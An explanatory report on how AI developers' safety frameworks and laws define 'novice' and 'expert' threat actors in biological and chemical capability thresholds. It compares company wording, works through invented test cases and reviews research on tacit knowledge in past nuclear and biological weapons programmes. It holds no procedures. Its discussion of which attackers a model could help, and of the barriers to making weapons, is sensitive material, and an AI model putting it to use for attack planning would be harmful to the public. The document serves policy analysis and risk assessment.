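# Defining novice and expert for threat actors in AI capability thresholds

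## What is an actor tier, and what does it do in an AI threshold?

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a developer has promised, or is legally required, to take further safety measures. Developers of the most capable AI systems make these promises in published safety policies. Some thresholds concern what a model can do on its own, but most of those in biology and chemistry concern what a person could do with the model's help, so the developer has to specify what sort of person. An actor tier is a class of possible attackers named in a threshold, such as "novice", "expert" or "well-resourced team".

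Actor tiers entered AI policy with the first company frameworks in 2023. In September, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) referred to "non-state attackers", a category that excluded about ten groups with the resources or backing of a state. In December, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) divided actors more finely into existing experts, people with basic training in a relevant field, and anyone.

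### The parts of a threshold

By May 2025, six large developers had settled on slight variations of one idea. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which these companies belong, describes it roughly as whether the model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with the other resources they could use.

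OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives a typical example. It defines two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. The High threshold for biology and chemistry is a single sentence, with the resulting obligations listed beside it. Together, the threshold and obligations have five parts.

| Part | OpenAI's version, April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Who gets the help | "novice" actors, meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" |
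| How much help | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables" them to succeed |
| Help to do what | "create known biological or chemical threats" |
| Compared with which baseline | "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021" |
| Consequence for the developer | Security controls at OpenAI's High standard, and misuse safeguards at the same standard before outside release |

Uplift is the usual word for how much more a person or group can achieve with the AI system than with a stated baseline of other tools. For example, someone who reads no Portuguese might work out half of a letter in an evening with a dictionary, but read all of it in a minute with a translation program. The uplift is the difference between those two results. "Counterfactual" in OpenAI's sentence refers to the same difference, since help that a person would have found anyway does not count. In 2023,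 Anthropic described a direct way to measure uplift, which is to recruit people with about the same expertise as real attackers, give the model to one group but not another, and compare how often they succeed. If 10 in 100 people managed a task without the model and 25 in 100 managed it with the model, the uplift would be 15 percentage points.

The companies write "significant", "meaningful" or "material" rather than specifying how many points are enough, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that this leaves developers to use their own judgment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, objects that it is unclear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. If a million people had the relevant background, that could mean anywhere from 100 people to all of them.

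The baseline is the set of tools an actor is assumed to have without the AI system. In the letter example, it was a dictionary. Had it been a bilingual neighbour, the uplift would have nearly vanished, even though the translation program would be just as good. OpenAI ties its baseline to 2021, the year before it released ChatGPT. The Forum's argument for a fixed year is that a moving baseline can hide danger. If developers compare every new model with whatever is already on the market, each may add only a little while the absolute level of ability keeps rising. The Forum also warns that a fixed year may prove too rigid in the long run. In its first policy, Anthropic allowed the baseline to shift as dangerous information became more widely available, but excluded other companies' language models on the grounds that a rival's dangerous product would not make its own acceptable.

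OpenAI's High and Critical levels differ in the task as well as the person, so they are not the same test applied to two kinds of people. High pairs novices with known threats, which have been made before. Critical pairs experts with highly dangerous novel threats, which would have to be designed. A model that could complete the whole production process without human intervention would also qualify as Critical.

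These obligations apply in practice. In its *ChatGPT agent System Card* of July 2025, OpenAI said it would treat ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code for its user, as High in biology and chemistry, and that it was activating the matching safeguards. Its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, launched in November 2026 with the same rating, according to *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (EconoTimes, 2026). The framework's wording may change, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, mainly because of events in cybersecurity (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

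A threshold of this kind is based on a threat model, a written account of who might cause a harm, with what means, by what route, and how likely it is. OpenAI keeps a threat model for each category of risk, and its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, reviews and approves it. These threat models cover severe harms, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For the High threshold in biology and chemistry, the fear is that terrorists without state backing will attack more often, using biological or chemical agents that already exist. The word "novice" in the threshold describes who the threat model expects to cause the harm.

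### Why it matters who gets the help

A translation program is no use to someone who already reads Portuguese and receives a letter in Portuguese. It is decisive for someone who doesn't know the language, needs to understand the letter today and has no other way to do so. The program's written output might again be no use to someone who cannot read at all.

Help with laboratory work could follow the same pattern. Suppose a model is good at explaining why a standard procedure has failed. A practised scientist mostly knows this already, so the model saves some time. A person who has the basics and lacks only that explanation may go from failing to succeeding. A complete beginner may fail either way, because they lack so much else. As an invented example, the success rate might rise from 60% to 62% for the scientist and from 1% to 20% for the person with the basics, but stay at zero for the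 beginner. An assessor who looked only at the scientist, or only at the beginner, would conclude that the model was close to harmless. The Frontier Model Forum makes the related point that information alone may not be enough for someone who has no laboratory and no way of getting dangerous materials.

So uplift does not necessarily shrink steadily as skill grows, and a developer cannot assume that a model that helps one tier only a little will also help the others only a little.

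The number of people in a tier also matters. In 2023, OpenAI published reasons for its thresholds. It rated helping existing experts make a known threat as only Medium, because "experts already have significant domain expertise and reputation". They could already do much of the work, and presumably they have more to lose. OpenAI's example of basic training was an introductory undergraduate biology course, which far more people have taken than have spent a career in the field. It described extending the ability to people with basic training as "a major increase in accessibility" that called for drastic action.

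The actor tier also explains how an old weapon can count as a new risk. OpenAI adds a category to its list of closely tracked dangers only if existing tools could not already bring about the outcome, including "by that threat actor, or for that cost". Something that governments managed decades ago can meet this condition if a lone individual could now do it.

The choice of tier also affects the safeguards, because those that would stop a student might not stop a funded organisation for long. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for help to people with basic technical backgrounds and another for help to a well-resourced team. At the lower threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that individuals and relatively small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That case would probably include safeguards that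 are hard to get around and precautions against opportunistic theft of the model. At the higher threshold, it recommends protections that hold against attackers with plenty of money and staff, which it thinks would probably mean security at about the fourth level of a scale from the research organisation RAND. These are recommendations to the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet them on its own. Some of the difference between the recommendations also comes from the harm involved, since the higher threshold covers novel weapons that could do damage on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

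### What goes into a tier label

Learning to drive illustrates most of what these labels combine. A credential is formal evidence of education or training, such as a degree or a driving licence. Hands-on skill is demonstrated ability to carry out practical work, with or without a credential. Someone who has driven tractors on a farm since she was twelve has this skill but may have no licence, and a person who passed the test thirty years ago may have hardly driven since. Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to put into words, such as how to feel when the clutch begins to grip in a manual car. People usually gain it by practice or by working beside someone skilled. OpenAI listed tacit knowledge in 2023 among the things a model might supply to experts, but how far a model can pass it on is disputed. Resources are money, equipment, materials, premises, time and helpers, and are treated separately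 from skill. A learner driver's resources include a car, fuel, somewhere quiet to practise, a free afternoon and a friend to sit alongside.

Tier labels in AI policy mix education, hands-on skill, money, equipment, time and team size, and companies use them differently. In the wordings that the Frontier Model Forum collected in 2025, Microsoft refers to doctorates, Meta to small cells of low or moderate skill, and Google DeepMind to a "low-resourced actor", while Anthropic assumes funding and up to a year of work. The Forum itself discusses equipment in terms of access to a laboratory.

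A label's everyday meaning is a poor guide to which of the six it covers. Anthropic's "well-resourced team" has millions of dollars, as the name suggests, but a footnote adds support from people with recent doctorates from leading programmes. "Novice" suggests a level of knowledge or skill, and OpenAI's definition mentions a technical background but not money, equipment, time or the number of people involved, so an assessor has to fill those in. Even the part about knowledge is easily changed in retelling. Fortune (2025) explained "novice uplift" as help that lets people with limited scientific knowledge create dangerous weapons. That description includes somebody who has never studied any science, who would lack the basic technical background in OpenAI's definition.

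### Three test cases

Three invented cases illustrate the difficulty. Each is deliberately strong in some of the six ingredients and weak in others.

- The modeller is a person with a doctorate in computational biology, almost no laboratory practice and little money.
- The technician is a person with no degree, ten years of laboratory work and little money.
- The funded team is five people with undergraduate science degrees, little laboratory practice, a million dollars and a year.

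Which of them is a "novice"?

The modeller has the best credential on the list but might still not know what to do at a laboratory bench. The technician would rank last by degree, but probably not if an assessor watched everyone work. Each member of the funded team individually matches Anthropic's example of a basic technical background, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. But they work together, and a million dollars could pay for equipment, training, or help from someone who already knows the work.

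OpenAI's definition does not settle it either. "Anyone with a basic relevant technical background" could set a minimum, in which case the modeller qualifies as a novice, and so does a professor of microbiology. Or it could mean people who have only that background. The doctorate then probably rules the modeller out, unless computational work is not "relevant" to making a weapon, and whether the technician is a novice depends on whether ten years in a laboratory is more than a basic background.

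## How do AI companies and laws describe novices and experts?

The other companies' definitions settle some of the three test cases, but not always in the same way. The modeller, who has a doctorate in computational biology, is an expert under Microsoft's definition. Google DeepMind's definition doesn't consider education, so the relevant fact would be that the modeller has little money.

In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum compiled a table of the threshold wording used by six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Half of it is now out of date, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have since reworded their thresholds for biology and chemistry. Microsoft reissued its framework in February 2026 with the same descriptions of people. OpenAI has kept its definition of a novice and used it again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document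 that covers its legal obligations in California and the EU. Amazon was still applying its framework in early 2026, in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026).

These six developers are only part of the industry. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, lists twelve developers with published policies.

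### Definitions by education

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) distinguishes three levels of skill. An expert has "PhD level education in related fields". A medium-skilled actor has, for example, a STEM education. Microsoft does not define low-skilled actors, who presumably have less education than that.

Microsoft then rates a model's risk by the skill of the person it helps and the type of threat involved. A model is Medium risk, and can be released under Microsoft's ordinary rules, if it gives an expert some assistance with a known threat. It is High risk if it gives meaningful uplift to an expert working on a novel threat, or to a medium-skilled person working on a known one. It is Critical if it gives meaningful uplift to an expert developing a highly dangerous novel threat, or significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person who wants to make and use a known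 threat. High and Critical models need further review and safeguards before release, and Critical models also need Microsoft's strongest security.

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons covers people with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)". The degree is the only example Anthropic gives, but someone without one could also qualify. The example includes any STEM degree, so a mathematics graduate who has never studied biology fits as well as a biochemistry graduate.

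A biology graduate therefore has a basic background in Anthropic's terms and medium skill in Microsoft's. Despite the different labels, both companies call for stronger safeguards once a model can significantly help this graduate make a known weapon. Unlike Anthropic, Microsoft has a further level for models that could help people with less education.

OpenAI requires the technical background to be "relevant", which might exclude the mathematician. It doesn't mention degrees, so "background" could refer to courses or to work. OpenAI also uses other terms for these people. As an example of the help it covers, the *Frontier Governance Framework* lists information that a "non-specialist" would struggle to find online or in manuals. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, a post about safeguards OpenAI was planning, refers to "people with minimal expertise". These terms don't all describe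 the same people. A hospital laboratory assistant in the second year of the job has a basic relevant technical background, but probably more than minimal expertise. A physics professor has a great deal of technical training but is a non-specialist in biology.

OpenAI does not define "expert" in either framework, although one of the two ways to reach its Critical threshold depends on the word. It is much more specific about the weapon, giving the example of a threat comparable to a novel agent in the most dangerous class used by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. An assessor therefore knows roughly how dangerous the result must be, but not whether the expert is a recent PhD graduate or someone who has run a laboratory for twenty years.

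### Definitions by resources

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers uplift to "low to medium resourced actors", whereas the wording in the Forum's table mentioned only a low-resourced actor. A professor of virology and a student both qualify if they have no money, while a rich amateur may not. Google DeepMind gives no figure for where "medium" ends, and its glossary does not define the phrase. It measures uplift in "reference scenarios", which presumably specify the actor's resources, but the framework does not describe them.

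Microsoft's levels differ by type of actor, while Google DeepMind's thresholds cover the same low to medium resourced actors and differ by severity of harm. Google DeepMind's main threshold requires additional expected harm at a "severe" scale, compared with a world without generative AI. In April 2026, the company added a lower threshold for attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm".

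Google DeepMind also uses the actor's resources to decide how well to protect the model from theft. It argues that the people likely to gain most from such a model are unlikely to pose a serious threat of theft by the standard of RAND's third class of attackers, which includes cybercrime syndicates. This is one reason it recommends security only slightly above the second of RAND's five levels. The argument holds only if people with little money also have little hacking ability, which is plausible for most of them but not guaranteed.

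Anthropic specifies the threat actor's resources only for novel weapons, where it is concerned that a model could "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier. A model meets this test if a well-resourced team could use it to do work, from design to deployment, that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In footnotes, Anthropic suggests that "a small number" might be hundreds and that "otherwise" might mean a world with only the best AI models of 2023. It adds that it means teams that would be realistic for actual attackers.

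Microsoft counts a person with a recent doctorate as an expert. In Anthropic's example, people with that training already support the team, and the expert it lacks is someone with perhaps a few hundred peers in the world. A model that gave its users only the knowledge of someone with a recent doctorate would add little to that team. Microsoft also assesses whether a model helps an expert, while Anthropic assesses whether it can replace one.

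Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, describes threat actors by their skill, resources and team size. Meta starts from outcomes it wants to prevent and describes who might cause each one. For known weapons of medium impact, it describes "small cells of low or moderate skill actors". For high-impact weapons with capabilities equivalent to known ones, it describes a well-resourced group of high-skilled actors. For novel biological weapons, it describes a high-skilled group with "extensive resources". Meta defines phrases such as "substantially contribute", but it does not explain the grades of skill or how having extensive resources differs from being well-resourced.

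Meta pays unusual attention to skilled people working with known types of weapon. It would rate a model as high-risk if releasing it could substantially help a skilled, well-resourced group produce a high-impact agent that already exists. Microsoft rates some assistance to an expert with a known threat as only Medium, and OpenAI's Critical threshold covers help to experts only when the threat is novel.

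Meta does mention degrees, but it uses them to describe the model, while the people in its scenario lack that education. Among the model abilities that could enable small cells, it lists graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry, PhD-level proficiency in the relevant speciality, and the ability to summarise technical information for "a non-expert audience".

### Definitions by lack of expertise

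Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* has a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it if its "expert-level, interactive instruction" would enable "a non-subject matter expert" to produce and deploy such a weapon reliably. This defines the person only by their lack of subject expertise, so it covers a teenager, an economist and a company of software engineers with ten million dollars.

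How skilled someone can be and still fall inside the threshold depends on the subject. The modeller is probably an expert if the subject is biology, and so falls outside, but if it is weapons, nearly every biologist in the world is a non-expert and falls inside.

Amazon's threshold for cyberattacks is more specific. It concerns a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations. A self-taught hacker could have this level of knowledge without a degree.

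Descriptions also vary between fields at other companies. Microsoft's Critical level for cyberattacks refers to a "well-resourced and expert actor". Its biological levels don't mention resources, but they specify that an expert has PhD-level education, which the cyberattack level does not. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* identifies people by their technical background in biology, but refers to "small organizations" in its cyber tiers.

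### The six ingredients compared

The table below covers the chemical and biological thresholds, which for some companies also include nuclear and radiological weapons. Quotation marks indicate words that the company uses without explaining them.

| Actor tier | Education | Hands-on skill | Money | Equipment | Time | Team size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Basic technical background, e.g. undergraduate STEM degree | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Individuals or groups |
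| Anthropic, novel weapons | Support from recent PhDs from top programmes | Not stated | Millions of dollars | Not stated | Not stated | A team, number not stated |
| OpenAI, novice | "Basic relevant technical background" | Possibly part of "background" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, expert | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
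| Microsoft, expert | PhD-level, in a related field | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft, medium-skilled | For example, STEM education | "Medium" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft, low-skilled | Not stated | "Low" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | Not stated | Not stated | "Low to medium resourced" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
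| Meta, known medium-impact weapons | Not stated | "Low or moderate" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Small cells, number not stated |
| Meta, high-impact weapons | Not stated | "High" | "Well-resourced" | Not stated | Not stated | A group, number not stated |
| Meta, novel biological weapons | Not stated | "High" | "Extensive resources" | Not stated | Not stated | A group, number not stated |
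| Amazon | Not stated, beyond a lack of subject expertise | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

None of the six companies gives a length of time, names any equipment, or describes something the person can already do at a laboratory bench. Google DeepMind and Meta mention "resources", which might include equipment, but they do not say so. The companies describe skill only with adjectives, if at all. Anthropic's "millions of dollars" is the only sum of money. Education is the most specific column, though only five of the twelve tiers mention education or a technical background.

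A company may have a view on something listed as "not stated." Meta's description of the actor doesn't include monetary costs or barriers such as access to restricted materials or laboratory facilities, but Meta says it may consider them when it tests a model. Anthropic's current threshold for known weapons omits the funding and the year of work that the company assumed in 2025. Companies may also record such assumptions in their threat models, but someone who has only the published threshold would have to guess them.

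Readers have to guess how some of these definitions apply to the technician and the funded team. The technician has no degree, so Microsoft's assessors would class this person as low-skilled if they went by schooling alone. They would then rate a model Critical if it significantly lowered the technician's barriers to making and using a known weapon. But a STEM education is only Microsoft's example of medium skill, so the assessors could also decide that ten years in a laboratory counts for at least as much and rate the same model High. Google DeepMind's threshold includes the technician because the technician lacks money. Meta's includes the technician only if a "small cell" can be one person.

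The funded team fits Anthropic's threshold for known weapons. It falls short of Anthropic's example for novel weapons because it has one million dollars rather than several million, and none of its members has a doctorate. Google DeepMind's wording doesn't make clear whether a million dollars is a medium amount.

### What the companies agree on

The Forum reported in 2025 that there was full consensus only on "the importance of measuring uplift for low-skilled actors developing bioweapons". It noted that Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also had thresholds for high-skilled people developing novel or highly dangerous weapons. Its example was a trained biologist who uses a model to design experiments more efficiently and so creates a dangerous new pathogen they could not otherwise have made. Anthropic now has a threshold of this kind, for well-resourced teams. Google DeepMind and Amazon still have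 no separate tier for experts.

This is an agreement to measure something, but it doesn't define who counts as low-skilled. The Forum uses several descriptions, including "non-experts" and people with "limited scientific expertise". It also gives three examples of backgrounds that thresholds can distinguish: no scientific background, a general STEM background, and an advanced degree in biology. Anthropic's lower threshold starts at a general STEM background, which Microsoft calls medium skill. Microsoft uses "low-skilled" only for people below that level. Both companies can therefore agree that low-skilled actors matter while having different people in mind, such as a chemistry graduate for Anthropic and someone who stopped studying science at sixteen for Microsoft.

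More capable AI agents could make any description of the user less informative. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) discusses agents that coordinate several specialised biological tools across a whole project, from scientific reasoning and planning to laboratory automation. If an agent does most of the thinking, the user's education may matter less than whether they can pay for an automated laboratory. OpenAI's Critical threshold already covers the extreme case, in which a model connected to the right equipment crosses the threshold without human intervention and there is no user to classify as a novice or expert.

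### Laws describe the help instead of the person

Company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. But the laws largely omit the frameworks' tiers of threat actor.

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. One of the listed ways this could happen is a model providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. "Expert" describes the quality of the help. The definition doesn't describe the person who receives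 it, so all six entries for SB 53 in the table above would be "not stated".

This makes some cases easier, because an assessor only has to decide whether the model's assistance is as good as an expert's, not whether the technician is a novice. But the uplift from that assistance still depends on who receives it. The law partly addresses this by requiring a material contribution and by excluding information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. Whether a contribution is material must often depend on what the user could have done alone, so the assessor still has to consider who the user is, without a legal definition to apply.

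Companies also use "expert" to describe the help a model gives. Amazon's threshold combines expert-level instruction with a non-expert user, and one of OpenAI's examples for its second tier is information "similar to direct interactions with subject matter experts". The word can also describe a test. Amazon's evaluation of Nova 2.0 Lite describes a benchmark called VCT, on which the model scored 0.29, as "expert-level". That score measures how well the model handles difficult questions, not how much a non-expert could do with the answers.

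New York's legislature took a similar approach to California's. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 defined a critical harm by its size (at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage) and by its means, which included the creation or use of these weapons. It did not specify a level of education or skill for the person responsible. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, and the amended act takes effect in January 2027.

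The EU's Code of Practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their obligations under the AI Act. According to the wording that METR (2025) reproduces in a sample framework for developers, the risks include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the impact that an attack could have. "Malicious" describes people's intent rather than their ability. Lower barriers matter most to people who could not have managed an attack before, while greater impact could also come from people who already could. The Code therefore covers both novices and experts without defining either, and leaves developers to set their own risk tiers.

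The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, cannot set legal thresholds, but its reports are an example of official usage. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared models with PhD-level experts in biology and chemistry. In cybersecurity, it described expert-level tasks as ones that typically require more than ten years of experience. No company in the table defines a tier by years of practice, a measure by which the technician would rank well above the modeller.

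### How company wording acquires legal force

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that includes the thresholds they use, so a company's own description of a novice can become part of a document it must legally follow. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its official framework under the law. The second of that framework's three tiers for chemical and biological risk contains the same sentence about novices as the High threshold in the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense in its main policy and deals with the SB 53 definition in a separate compliance document.

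OpenAI's two frameworks use the same sentence but apply it to different harms. The *Preparedness Framework* concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risks of more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, in line with the Californian law. A person with a basic technical background and a model's help might have some chance of killing more than 50 people but no realistic chance of killing thousands. An assessor could therefore reach different conclusions about the same novice and model under the two frameworks.

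## Does a degree show that someone can do the practical work?

When companies describe a threat actor in any detail, they mostly describe the actor's education, as Microsoft and Anthropic do. This is convenient because an assessor can picture a graduate more easily than a level of manual skill. But the thresholds concern people who make something, so they should mention education only if it is a fair guide to what a person can do in a laboratory.

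Sociologists and historians of science have doubted for decades that a degree shows someone can do the practical work. Many of them think that an educated person with good instructions but no practice will usually fail, and that this is a main reason biological weapons are hard to make. A RAND paper published in December 2025 argues that AI safety assessments rely too heavily on this idea, because a language model can put most of what an attacker needs into words.

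### Knowledge that people cannot easily explain

The idea of tacit knowledge comes mainly from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who wrote about how research works. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's 2013 article in a CIA journal, quotes Polanyi's summary that "we can know more than we can tell." Polanyi feared that governments would try to plan science, so he argued that the knowledge behind it was too personal for any state to possess. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, a 2026 blog post from the University of Virginia, recounts that the economist Friedrich Hayek had made a related point in 1945, that buyers and sellers act on local knowledge they often can't put into words.

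On Polanyi's view, the modeller's doctorate is evidence of book learning and of whatever unwritten skill comes from computational research, but not of skill at the bench. The technician should have plenty of bench skill but may be unable to explain much of it, so they might do worse in an interview than at work.

Polanyi's phrase doesn't explain why people can't tell what they know. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge stays unspoken because someone wants to keep it secret or hasn't noticed that other people lack it, but people could write all of it down. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body. A physicist can write out the rules for balancing a bicycle, but nobody learns to ride by reading them. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking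 part. Cyclists need it in traffic to understand local habits about who gives way.

An AI model could therefore give the modeller much of the relational kind, which is only information that nobody had passed on. It could also tell the modeller which skills to practise, but the modeller would still have to practise them. It would probably help least with the collective kind, such as a laboratory's shared sense of when a result is good enough to build on. The technician already has all three kinds for familiar tasks but might have to relearn some of them in an unfamiliar laboratory.

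Collins had seen the problem in an early study of a new type of laser. Laboratories that had only the written instructions could not make a working copy. The laboratories that succeeded had exchanged visits or talked at length with people who already had one. The inventors did not know exactly which of their habits mattered. These were all professional research laboratories, so a physics degree did not separate the people who could build the laser from those who couldn't.

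### Talking like an expert

*The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) draws a distinction that is directly relevant to the modeller. Contributory expertise is the ability to do a specialist activity competently. Interactional expertise is the ability to talk about it fluently with the people who do it, without being able to do it oneself. Collins himself had interactional expertise in gravitational wave physics. According to Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, he spent more than three decades studying physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. He learned to follow and join their technical discussions, but he could not have built a detector.

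The modeller has contributory expertise in computational biology. After years of meetings with experimental colleagues, the modeller may also have interactional expertise in laboratory work, and could then give good answers to an assessor's questions about experiments the modeller has never performed.

Collins and Evans also call people like the technician "experience-based experts", meaning that they have specialist ability that no degree or certificate recognises. They reject the phrase "lay expert" because they consider these people simply experts. One example is a group of sheep farmers in Cumbria, who understood their land and animals in ways that visiting government scientists did not. Collins and Evans restrict the term to specialist abilities that only small groups have. The technician's ten years therefore count towards expertise in the kinds of work the technician did, and much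 less towards expertise in biology in general.

The two authors wanted to know whose advice governments should take on technical questions, such as whether British beef was safe to eat, and weren't thinking about weapons. Their distinction explains how a person can sound competent without being competent, but it can't predict how large the gap between the two will be for a particular task. The best evidence on the size of that gap comes from people who tried to do difficult work from someone else's instructions.

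### Copying a nuclear weapon

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, asked whether the world could forget how to build nuclear weapons if everyone stopped for long enough. Their evidence, as MacKenzie explains in *Knowing Machines*, came from the history of the first American bomb, interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories, and the experience of countries that built the bomb later.

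The American physicists expected designing the atomic bomb to be the easy part. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their research, Mackenzie and Spinardi recall that Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised a colleague not to join the design laboratory at Los Alamos because the job would be too simple. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. When it needed to study a new material that existed only in minute quantities, it hired an entomologist and other biologists because they were good at handling tiny samples, although their degrees would have made them look like a strange choice.

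The interviews came from a much later period, when designers had powerful computers and decades of records. The designers still said that a newcomer with a background in the relevant physics needed about five years to become useful, and perhaps ten to become fully competent. One had tried to write a classified textbook on the subject and given up. By one estimate, the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Younger designers asked senior colleagues to check their results.

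Countries that tried to copy a known design also struggled. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of an American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but they still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans took to build the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although it had scientists who had worked on the original. According to American officials, China gave Pakistan a proven design, and Pakistan still needed several years to master part of it. Iraq bought much of its equipment abroad but lacked skilled people.

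MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge several weaknesses in this evidence. Most of these countries had to produce the nuclear material as well as design the weapon, so nobody can tell how much of the four years was spent acquiring skill. Some of the designers wanted nuclear testing to continue, which gave them a reason to stress the human judgement they trained through testing. The physicists at Los Alamos may also have lacked textbook knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy, which more reading could supply. Every well-documented programme aimed to produce a sophisticated weapon, so MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out that a less skilled group might make a crude one.

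Dennis describes a case with fewer of these difficulties. In 1952, the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California. Its staff were well trained and could read everything Los Alamos had written, yet their first two tests failed. They were also trying unusual designs and materials, so inexperience was probably not the only cause. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" rather than a show stopper, because it makes a programme fail more often at first, cost more and take longer.

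The same laboratory later ran an experiment with three people who resembled the modeller. They were young physicists with doctorates, and Livermore chose them because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons. They had to produce a credible weapon design on paper using only unclassified sources, and Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* reports that they succeeded. Their education was good evidence that they could do this, but the experiment did not show whether any of them could have made a single component.

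### Making biological weapons from instructions

Biological programmes depend less on scarce material than nuclear ones do, so skill might matter more in them. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) studied past state programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, and concluded that gathering the right information and experts did not guarantee success. She also claims, according to a summary by George Mason University (2024), where she teaches, that a thorough understanding of the civilian uses of biological agents does not easily turn into weapons expertise. If so, even the technician's experience would only partly carry over to weapons work.

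Her more recent article, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, describes two Soviet weapons that one institute in Russia designed and other sites had to produce. The production sites received extensive instructions and samples, but their staff could not make the weapons until the designers came to help. One factory, in Kazakhstan, took five years to succeed. A visiting team filled the gaps in the staff's knowledge, but adapting the process to the local equipment, skills and conditions took three more years of testing. The final product differed from the Russian original.

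This is strong evidence that documents alone can be insufficient even for people with state funding, a purpose-built factory and, presumably, the relevant qualifications. It is less useful for estimating how long a small group would need, because the factory was trying to produce a military weapon on an industrial scale and some of the delay came from the site itself.

Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that one person's education is the wrong thing to measure. In her account, individuals have personal knowledge, some of it unconscious, which they pass on by working side by side. Teams have communal knowledge that no single member fully possesses and that tends to disappear when the team splits up. Organisations have habits that help people learn from each other or prevent them from doing so, and the secrecy of an illegal programme usually makes this learning harder. A million dollars could buy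 equipment and courses for the funded team's five science graduates, but they would still have to learn to work together, in secret, within a year.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its unemployed weapons scientists would sell their knowledge to hostile states or terrorists. Kathleen Vogel's *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* examines how the Soviet programme produced and moved knowledge, and argues that governments poorly understood how such transfers happen. If much of a weapons scientist's ability depended on former colleagues and equipment, a CV would overstate what the scientist could do for a buyer. Vogel (2013) later urged analysts to discuss more openly what specific knowledge a biological threat requires.

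These studies mostly concern programmes that began before the internet. Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, agree that discussions of biological weapons often neglect tacit knowledge, but they found that information and communications technology had helped to erode parts of it. A video can show a movement that a written manual could only describe, and a beginner can ask strangers online why something went wrong. On this account, tacit knowledge is a real barrier that is getting lower, and a study of a factory in the 1980s can't establish how high it is now.

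Equipment can also lower the skill a task requires. Dennis mentions a laboratory technique, now routine, that at first worked in each laboratory only for one technician with "golden hands". An assessor at that time should have looked for this ability among the technicians rather than the professors. Manufacturers later built the skill into a machine, and users today need only learn to operate it.

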